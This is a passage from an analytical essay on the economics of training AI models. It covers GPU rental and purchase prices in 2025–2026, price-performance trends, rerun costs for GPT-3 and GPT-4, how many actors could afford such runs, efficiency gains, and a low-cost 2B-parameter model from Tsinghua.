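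Smaller cloud providers responded to the shortage more directly by raising prices. Nebius raised its prices in October for the second time in three months, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

AWS's reserved rates also give little reason to choose a newer chip. At 40% utilisation, the July prices work out as follows:

| Chip | Per GPU-hour | Per 10^21 FLOP |
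|---|---|---|
| A100 (cheaper version) | $1.48 | $3,280 |
| H100 | $5.19 | $3,640 |
| B200 | $12.36 | $3,810 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $10.58 | $3,270 |

The six-year-old A100 cost less per FLOP than the H100 or an ordinary B200. The A100 and the GB200 system were the cheapest, probably because neither is on TradingPedia's list of chips with new rates. Repeating GPT-3's run on A100s would have cost about 10% less than on H100s, but would have required more than three times as many chips to finish in the same time.

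### How much speed a chip buyer gets per dollar

Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of purchase price. For several years, the usual estimate was that it doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 32% a year. Epoch AI used this trend, based on 470 GPUs, for its 2023 estimates of training costs. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still used the same rate, citing a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu.

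Epoch AI's newer estimate is that computing per dollar grew 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence range is 36% to 66% a year. Epoch AI adjusts for inflation. Without that adjustment the rate is 45%, which is the better comparison for the nominal rents above.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on H100s and H200s. It then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 had on average 91% better price-performance than those bought in 2024.

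Epoch AI calculates the average for each quarter like this:

price-performance = total speed of the chips sold / total spending on them

Each chip therefore counts toward the average in proportion to the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on GB300s, which offered 2.33 times as much speed per dollar as an H100, and $16 billion on GB200s, which offered 1.76 times as much. Across all chips, the average that quarter was 2.3 times the H100's speed per dollar, up from 0.9 times in the first quarter of 2023.

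That is a 2.5-fold increase in under three years, or about 40% a year. The published 49% is higher because it comes from a line fitted to all 12 quarters, and the first quarter was somewhat better than the three after it. When growth is this uneven, a rate calculated from three years of data depends a lot on the method.

Epoch AI also measures speed differently from the reruns, which use 16-bit speed. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. So a chip doesn't score higher just for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

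Without that adjustment, the trend depends on the number format. *To Store or To Regenerate* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted trends to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the price of a given speed fell by 30% a year in 16-bit formats and by 41% in the shortest format each chip supports. The 16-bit rate is the relevant one for repeating an old run, and it means 43% more speed per dollar each year.

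Even the 16-bit rate may be a little high for the chips compared here. Zheng and colleagues give a price of $92 per trillion FLOP per second for the V100, released in 2017, and $16 for the B200, released in 2024, which is a fall of about 22% a year. The fitted rate is probably steeper because the data also include older chips, such as the P100 of 2016.

Neither Google nor Amazon sold its own chips to outsiders in this period, so Epoch AI prices them at what the companies pay to have them made, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as an H100. An outside customer could not get that ratio, because Google adds a margin when it rents the chip out.

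This makes the average look better for outsiders than it is, but it doesn't explain the growth. For just the NVIDIA chips that Epoch AI lists separately, the average rose from 0.75 to 2.1 times an H100's over the same period, or 46% a year.

### Why rents and chip prices part

A provider's rent has to cover the chip's loss of value, interest on the money used to buy it, power and other running costs, and the hours when nobody rents it, and whatever is left is profit. Epoch AI treated cloud prices as an upper bound on the cost of training because an owner pays the same costs without the provider's margin.

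For the B200, IntuitionLabs, a vendor that publishes a guide to GPU prices, cites a typical price of $450,000 for a server with eight chips, or about $56,000 per chip. It also cites running costs of $240,000 to $410,000 a year for a rack of 72 GB300s, which comes to $3,300–5,700 per chip. Suppose a B200 costs the same to run, lasts five years and has a customer 85% of the time:

| Part of the rent | Assumption | Per rented hour |
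|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | $56,000 over five years | $1.50 |
| Interest | 10% a year on half the purchase price | $0.38 |
| Running costs | $3,300–5,700 a year | $0.45–0.76 |
| Total before profit | | $2.33–2.64 |

The interest rate is a guess, and so is the assumption that a B200 costs as much to run as a GB300. But the total is close to the $2.60–2.90 per used hour that IntuitionLabs cites for a GB300.

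Ornn's B200 index stood at $2.31 in early March 2026, about equal to the lower total, so a provider charging that price would have made no profit. At September's $6.75, the same provider would have made more than $4 an hour, because the chip's costs had hardly changed since March.

Two assumptions affect the cost most. If the chip were rented only half the time, the cost per rented hour would be about $4.00 to $4.50. If it lasted three years instead of five, the cost per rented hour would rise by $1.00.

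How long a GPU stays worth renting was seriously disputed in 2025. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compared AI companies with Bitcoin miners, who spread the cost of their machines over five years in their accounts although newer models made the old ones uneconomic after about 16 months. It appeared in October, when H100 contract prices were lowest. The worry seemed much weaker a year later. At $6.75 an hour, our provider would recover the $56,000 in about 15 months, before interest, if the rent stayed that high. But many providers had already signed longer contracts at lower rates.

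In the short run, demand sets the rent, rather than either cost. The number of chips in data centres can't grow quickly, so when demand rises, customers bid up the rent on existing chips. When demand falls, an owner is better off accepting any rent above the running costs than leaving the chip idle. For the B200 in the table, that minimum is well under $1 an hour. The maximum is what an hour is worth to the customer. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If so, rents could rise a long way before customers stopped renting.

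The table shows the swings as the number of months of continuous rent that would equal the chip's purchase price. It uses the prices from Zheng and colleagues for the V100 and B200 and Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 for the H100. These prices are for the chip without a server.

| Chip | Date of rent | Purchase price | Rent per hour | Months of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2020 | $11,500 | $1.50 | 11 |
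| H100 | October 2025 | $26,000 | $1.70 | 21 |
| B200 | Early March 2026 | $40,000 | $2.31 | 24 |
| H100 | September 2026 | $26,000 | $3.28 | 11 |
| B200 | September 2026 | $40,000 | $6.75 | 8 |

By this measure, October 2025 was an unusually good time to rent an H100. By September 2026, the ratio of its rent to its purchase price had returned to about the V100's level in 2020. This suggests that much of the 44% yearly growth to October 2025 came from a temporary glut. The 23% yearly growth to September 2026 may be closer to the growth from better chips alone.

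Purchase prices can rise too, though so far by much less than rents. NVIDIA has told large customers that its newest systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The increase covers whole systems, including memory and networking. A 15% increase would add about $0.28 an hour to the provider's costs in the example, which is small compared with the rise in rents during 2026.

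### Who gets the gain from a faster chip

On 7 September 2026, the B200 had 2.3 times the H100's peak speed but 2.1 times its rent, so a renter who switched got only about 11% more FLOP per dollar. Most of the improvement went to chip owners, since someone buying chips got 48% more speed per dollar. The B200 cost $40,000 for 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, and the H100 cost $26,000 for 989 trillion.

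By late November, that small advantage was gone. EconoTimes gives $9.52 for the B200 and $2.95 for the H100, a ratio of 3.2, so the same computation cost 42% more on the B200.

Customers probably pay this much because they want the B200 for work other than training. SemiAnalysis notes that the newest systems are the best choice for running large mixture-of-experts models, while training can be cheapest on H100s. If demand from companies running finished models sets the B200's rent, the rent will reflect how much faster the chip runs those models, which may be well over 2.3 times.

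Posted prices show the same preference for new chips over a longer period. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compares median on-demand rates across 75 providers in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour for chips released since 2024, and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips and providers changed between the two dates, so some of the increase in the newest group may come from a larger share of the more expensive B200s and B300s.

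## How many actors could afford a given run

When a training run gets cheaper, more companies, universities and governments should be able to pay for it. On one-year H100 contracts, renting GPT-4's compute cost about $45 million in early 2023, $25 million in October 2025 and $35 million in March 2026. If the number of actors who can afford a run is inversely proportional to its cost, the number who could afford this one rose by 79% and then fell by 28%.

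Nobody knows the actual number, and it depends on more than the price of renting compute. Training methods improve, budgets grow, and a team needs experience as well as money. Many people also have no reason to train a model because they can download one.

### Access for small spenders, performance for large ones

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of who gains when training gets cheaper. It has two steps:

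performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves when chips get better or cheaper. The function f_a converts FLOP into directly measurable performance, such as a model's error on new text, and improves when training methods do. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect), and every actor gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

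They illustrate this with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A certain ability appears only in models above some level of performance, which none of the three can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches that level first, then the smaller company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer's models are far past it.

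GPT-3 shows how large the performance effect can be. Lambda estimated in 2020 that the run would cost $4.66 million. In October 2025, $4.66 million could rent 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, over 12 times GPT-3's compute. But three years earlier, OpenAI had already used about five times that rentable amount to train GPT-4.

At H100 contract prices, a fixed sum bought 28% less compute in March 2026 than in October 2025. Pilz and colleagues assume that a fixed sum buys more compute every year, which stopped being true for renters in 2026. Developers who owned their chips or had long contracts at older rates didn't pay more for the chips they already had, so higher rents probably widened the gap between the largest developers and everyone else.

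### Whether the largest spenders stay ahead

In the simple model, leaders stay ahead because each improvement helps them too. Pilz and colleagues think the real gap is likely to be wider, partly because leaders' budgets grow instead of staying fixed. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leaders also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4, so its improvements reach others mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent rediscovery. Companies such as Google and Amazon also design their own chips, which their teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than cloud customers do.

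A small lead can also be worth a lot. In trading or court, the slightly better model may win most of the time. An early leader can also build its model into products that are hard for customers to leave, and so keep those customers after rivals catch up.

Leaders could lose their advantage over smaller actors in several ways. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task barely improves accuracy and small actors can catch up. Returns to compute also diminish well before any ceiling, and Pilz and colleagues accept that rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect. Leaders could also run short of good training data, and they can't increase their spending exponentially forever.

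Staff time is another limit. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, note that even the largest developers have few staff compared with the open-source community. They put OpenAI at 375 employees and Anthropic at 160 in 2023. Such companies could take on more projects as training gets cheaper, but they may have time for only a few of them. Smaller actors can therefore lead in areas that the large developers ignore, though that is a weaker form of catching up than matching the large developers' best models.

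The reasons to expect a lasting lead in general-purpose models seem stronger to me than the objections, mainly because budgets have grown much faster than rents have fallen. GPT-4 took 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and OpenAI trained it only about two years later.

### Who could repeat GPT-3 by 2022

Several groups tried to match GPT-3 soon after OpenAI announced it in May 2020. Google's sister company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after about seven months. Google took around 18 months to produce its own better model, PaLM. Meta published the first successful explicit copy, OPT-175B, about two years after GPT-3.

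By September 2022, 13 known models of roughly GPT-3's type had been trained with at least 10^23 FLOP. As far as outsiders could tell, they all came from AI companies with over $10 million in capital or from partnerships with such companies. BLOOM came from a partnership in which Hugging Face led the work and French research agencies paid over $3 million for compute. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as a 20-billion-parameter model, using compute that CoreWeave donated.

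The table gives estimates from 2022 of what the original and Meta's copy took.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

These figures imply that the final run became seven times cheaper in two years, which is probably an overestimate. The estimate for GPT-3 has a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and a calculation from OpenAI's measured speed and Lambda's price gives $5.3 million, near the bottom of that range. If the run cost $5.3 million, the cost fell by a factor of about three.

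Teams could partly make up for a lack of experience by spending more on compute. The same 2022 estimates put the total compute budget at about $2 million for a leading laboratory and $10 million for four people with two years' combined experience training models with billions of parameters. The budgets differ because an expert team wastes less chip time and needs fewer trial runs.

Suppose experts reach 50% utilisation and use twice the final run's compute in total, while the small team reaches 30% and uses five times the final run's compute. At the November 2026 on-demand median of $3.98 per H100-hour, GPT-3's compute would then cost the experts $1.4 million and the small team $5.9 million. The small team would pay about four times as much, whereas the November median is 2.3 times the lowest H100 contract price. The assumptions are rough, but a team's experience seems to affect the cost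 more than when it rents.

Paying ten engineers $150,000 a year for six months would add $750,000, almost as much as the $878,000 cost of the final run at the November rent and 40% utilisation. That salary is a 2022 assumption and would be low for people with this experience.

Other obstacles became smaller. Free software such as Megatron-LM spared later teams much of the work of splitting a large model across GPUs. Later teams also benefited from knowing that the approach worked. DeepMind probably passed GPT-3 so quickly because it was already taking large language models seriously, while Google, which had plenty of money, started later.

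### From prices to numbers of actors

An illustration shows how the number of actors might respond to rents. Suppose the number who can spend at least B dollars on a run is proportional to 1/B, so that halving the cost doubles the number. This is a natural first guess because company sizes roughly follow the same pattern. It can be made more general by adding an exponent:

number of actors = constant / B^k

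When the cost halves, the number of actors who can afford the run doubles if k = 1 and quadruples if k = 2. The table applies this to GPT-4's compute at H100 contract prices. Its figures are relative to early 2023, which is set to 100, and are not estimates of how many actors there were.

| Date | Cost | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $45 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
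| October 2025 | $25 million | 134 | 179 | 322 |
| March 2026 | $35 million | 114 | 130 | 168 |

The change is in the same direction in every column, but its size depends heavily on k. A 2022 forecast assumed that if a GPT-3-quality model became three times cheaper, ten times as many actors could afford to train one, which implies k = 2.1. On that basis, about 100 more actors would have trained such a model within two years. The forecast fell to 20 after allowing for the shortage of skilled people, which would have prevented most of the actors who could pay from doing the work.

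The illustration also assumes fixed budgets, which is badly wrong. In 2025, Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale. Renting GPT-4's compute cost about $25 million that October, nearly ten times what renting GPT-3's cost in 2020 at the same utilisation. With k = 1 and fixed budgets, there should have been about a tenth as many models at GPT-4's scale as the 13 at GPT-3's scale, but there were more than twice as many. The two counts follow different rules, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Developers were willing to spend far more in 2025 than in 2020, and this mattered more than any change in rents.

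The more than 30 models also came from a smaller number of developers. OpenAI trained both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and other large developers release new models regularly. But more actors could train such a model than have done so. Many large companies and most governments could find $35 million but have no reason to spend it this way, and a rise or fall of $10 million probably makes little difference to them. Rents matter most to actors whose budgets are close to the cost of the run, and there may be few of them for a run as large as GPT-4's. A customer also has to find thousands of linked GPUs, which was sometimes impossible in 2026 at any price.

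Actors can also pool their money. Chan and colleagues cite a method for training on computers in different places. It took 1.7 to 3.5 times as long as training in a data centre, over a network 100 times slower. If the method worked at GPT-3's scale and costs rose in proportion to time, the $878,000 rerun would cost $1.5 million to $3.1 million, or $15,000 to $31,000 each for 100 participants. But this would take a lot of coordination, and the calculation leaves out other difficulties of training a large model this way.

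### Better methods compared with cheaper chips

Better training methods lower the cost of reaching a fixed capability even when rental prices don't fall. Published estimates for language models suggest that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 60 each year. The cases below, some of which involve image classifiers, are mostly at or below the low end of that range.

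| Fixed performance | Period | Fall in compute | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Image classification, later study | 2012–2022 | Halved every nine months | 2.5-fold |
| GPT-3's predicted error, MosaicML's recipe | 2020–2022 | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Roughly GPT-2's performance, Karpathy's runs | July 2024 – January 2026 | 7.9-fold | 4.0-fold |

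Pilz and colleagues cite the two image results. The last row measures GPU-hours rather than FLOP.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. MosaicML's calculation changes only the size of the model and the amount of text. Karpathy's runs also include better data. A newer model may also learn from text written by a stronger one, which makes training cheaper but relies on someone else's much larger run. An estimate that includes all of this will be far higher than one that only compares training algorithms.

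The choice of test also matters, because the compute needed to reach a given score may fall faster than the compute needed to match the original model at everything. The compute needed may also fall unusually fast in the first year after an ability appears, because the first developer had no chance to optimise for it.

The compute needed to match any one model can't have kept falling 60-fold a year for long. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If that rate had held since then, training a model of the same quality would cost less than $2 at November 2026 rents. At 3-fold a year, it would cost about $550,000, which is conceivable.

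Even the low end of the range is much faster than the growth in computing per dollar of rent, which was 23% or 44% a year depending on the end date. Methods that improve 3-fold a year offset a one-third rise in rents in about three months, and methods that improve 1.7-fold a year offset it in six or seven. So the number of actors who could train a GPT-4-quality model probably grew in 2026, although fewer could afford the compute used for GPT-4 itself. Training such a model with less compute still required knowing the newer methods, and leading developers don't publish all of theirs.

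### Puro-2B, a small laboratory's model

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a 2-billion-parameter language model for $6,890. The group compared it with Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, and its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives each model's average score on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge.

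| Model | Cost of final run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Not given | 55.1 |
| Puro-2B, shorter run | $4,370 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best version | $6,890 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not given | 60.7 |

The best version, which was somewhat larger than both Qwen models, beat the older one and came within three points of the newer one. The shorter run beat Qwen2-1.5B by less than half a point and did worse on mathematics and programming.

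Training took 17.6 days, at first on 24 consumer graphics cards (NVIDIA's RTX 5090) and later on 96. It used 1.4 trillion tokens, or 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule. At 40% utilisation, the same compute would take 11,800 H100-hours and cost $47,000 at the November 2026 median price, almost seven times the cost Luo and colleagues report.

Most of that difference comes from the rent. Their 22,514 GPU-hours work out to about $0.31 each, a thirteenth of the H100's price. Each card did about half as much arithmetic per hour as an H100 at 40% utilisation. The group estimates that doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit cut the GPU-hours needed for the same quality by a quarter. The result is $410 per 10^21 FLOP, well below even the $713 that Ornn's B200 index implied in early March 2026. A model of GPT-3's size would be much harder to train this way, because it has to be split across many cards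 that exchange data constantly.

Better training methods also helped. In the second part of the run, the group showed the model its better data later and averaged several saved copies of the model at the end. The group estimates that an ordinary run would have cost 2.4 times as much to reach the same score. Luo and colleagues say that some test questions may have been in the later data, which could explain part of the benefit. The advantage persisted after further training with such overlap filtered out, so the overlap probably doesn't explain all of it.

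The $6,890 covers only the GPU time for the final run, and the investment firm Yanfu Investments provided GPUs for free. If the whole project used 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, as in the projects that Cottier and colleagues studied, all the compute would cost $8,300 to $27,600. The paper has 11 authors, whose time almost certainly cost more than that.

Still, many university departments can now afford the compute for such a model. Using the same accounting, Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger model with a public recipe, would cost about $719,000, and that training Meta's Llama-3.2-3B would cost over $1.5 million. SmolLM3 scored several points higher than Puro-2B, so these aren't prices for the same quality.

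The group's fitted curve implies that each doubling of spending on the second part of an ordinary run adds about one point to the average score, so a laboratory with ten times the money for that part would gain only three or four points. This understates the advantage of a richer laboratory, which would normally train a larger model instead.

### A projection from 2023

In 2023, Chan and colleagues calculated how long it would take for the cost of training a GPT-4-quality model to fall from a reported $100 million to $1,000. They assumed that the cost would halve every nine months, a rate they took from the image-classification study. At that rate, it would take nearly 17 halvings, or about 12 years. They meant the result as an illustration of how long pretraining might stay expensive.

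The cost of repeating GPT-4's own compute has fallen far more slowly than by half every nine months. At that rate, starting in early 2023, the H100 contract cost would have fallen to $4.5 million by October 2025, less than a fifth of the actual $25 million.

But the projection concerns a model of the same quality, and on that measure it looks about right or even cautious:

- Karpathy's 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 over seven years is a halving every nine months.
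- The fall from Lambda's $4.6 million for GPT-3 to MosaicML's $450,000 two years later is a halving about every seven months.
- Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, which is a halving about every six months.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check. DeepSeek-V3 seems likely to be at least as good as the original GPT-4. If it is, the cost of training a model that good fell from $78 million, Cottier and colleagues' cloud estimate, to $5.6 million in 28 months, which is also a halving about every seven months.

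The projection may be too slow because the nine-month rate covers only better methods. If computing per dollar also doubled every two years, the cost would halve about every six and a half months and reach $1,000 in nine years. The projection could also be too fast, because it requires a 100,000-fold fall in cost. The largest fall in these examples is 600-fold, and savings could become harder to find long before the cost reaches $1,000. The rise in rents matters little on this timescale, since a one-third increase delays the projection by less than four months.

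### When people can download a model instead

Anyone who can download a finished model has little reason to pay to repeat the run that produced it. DeepSeek released V3's parameters, and its own fine-tuning of the model took only 5,000 GPU-hours. At the November 2026 median price, those hours cost about $20,000, compared with $11.1 million for the whole run. If the number of actors who can afford a budget B is proportional to 1/B, about 560 times as many could afford the fine-tuning as the whole run. Chan and colleagues describe methods that make fine-tuning cheaper. On GPT-3, one of these methods, LoRA, adjusted about 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, with apparently similar results.

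This is a strong objection to using rerun costs to estimate how many people have access to an ability. Pilz and colleagues also note that releasing a model lets others skip the investment, and that the developer can't undo the release. Once a model is public, the relevant costs are those of running and adapting it.

The cost of repeating a training run matters more when no suitable model is public. OpenAI, for example, has never released GPT-4's parameters. When a model is public, a small group could fine-tune it instead, but Chan and colleagues are unsure how easily the group could add an ability the model lacks, because suitable data may be hard to find.

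Some researchers need to train from scratch even when they could download a good model. For example, they have to train a model at least twice to learn how the order of the training data affects it. Luo and colleagues built their recipe for this kind of work and released the data and code along with the parameters. To choose their training data, though, they continued training a downloaded model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, on samples from different sources and compared the results.
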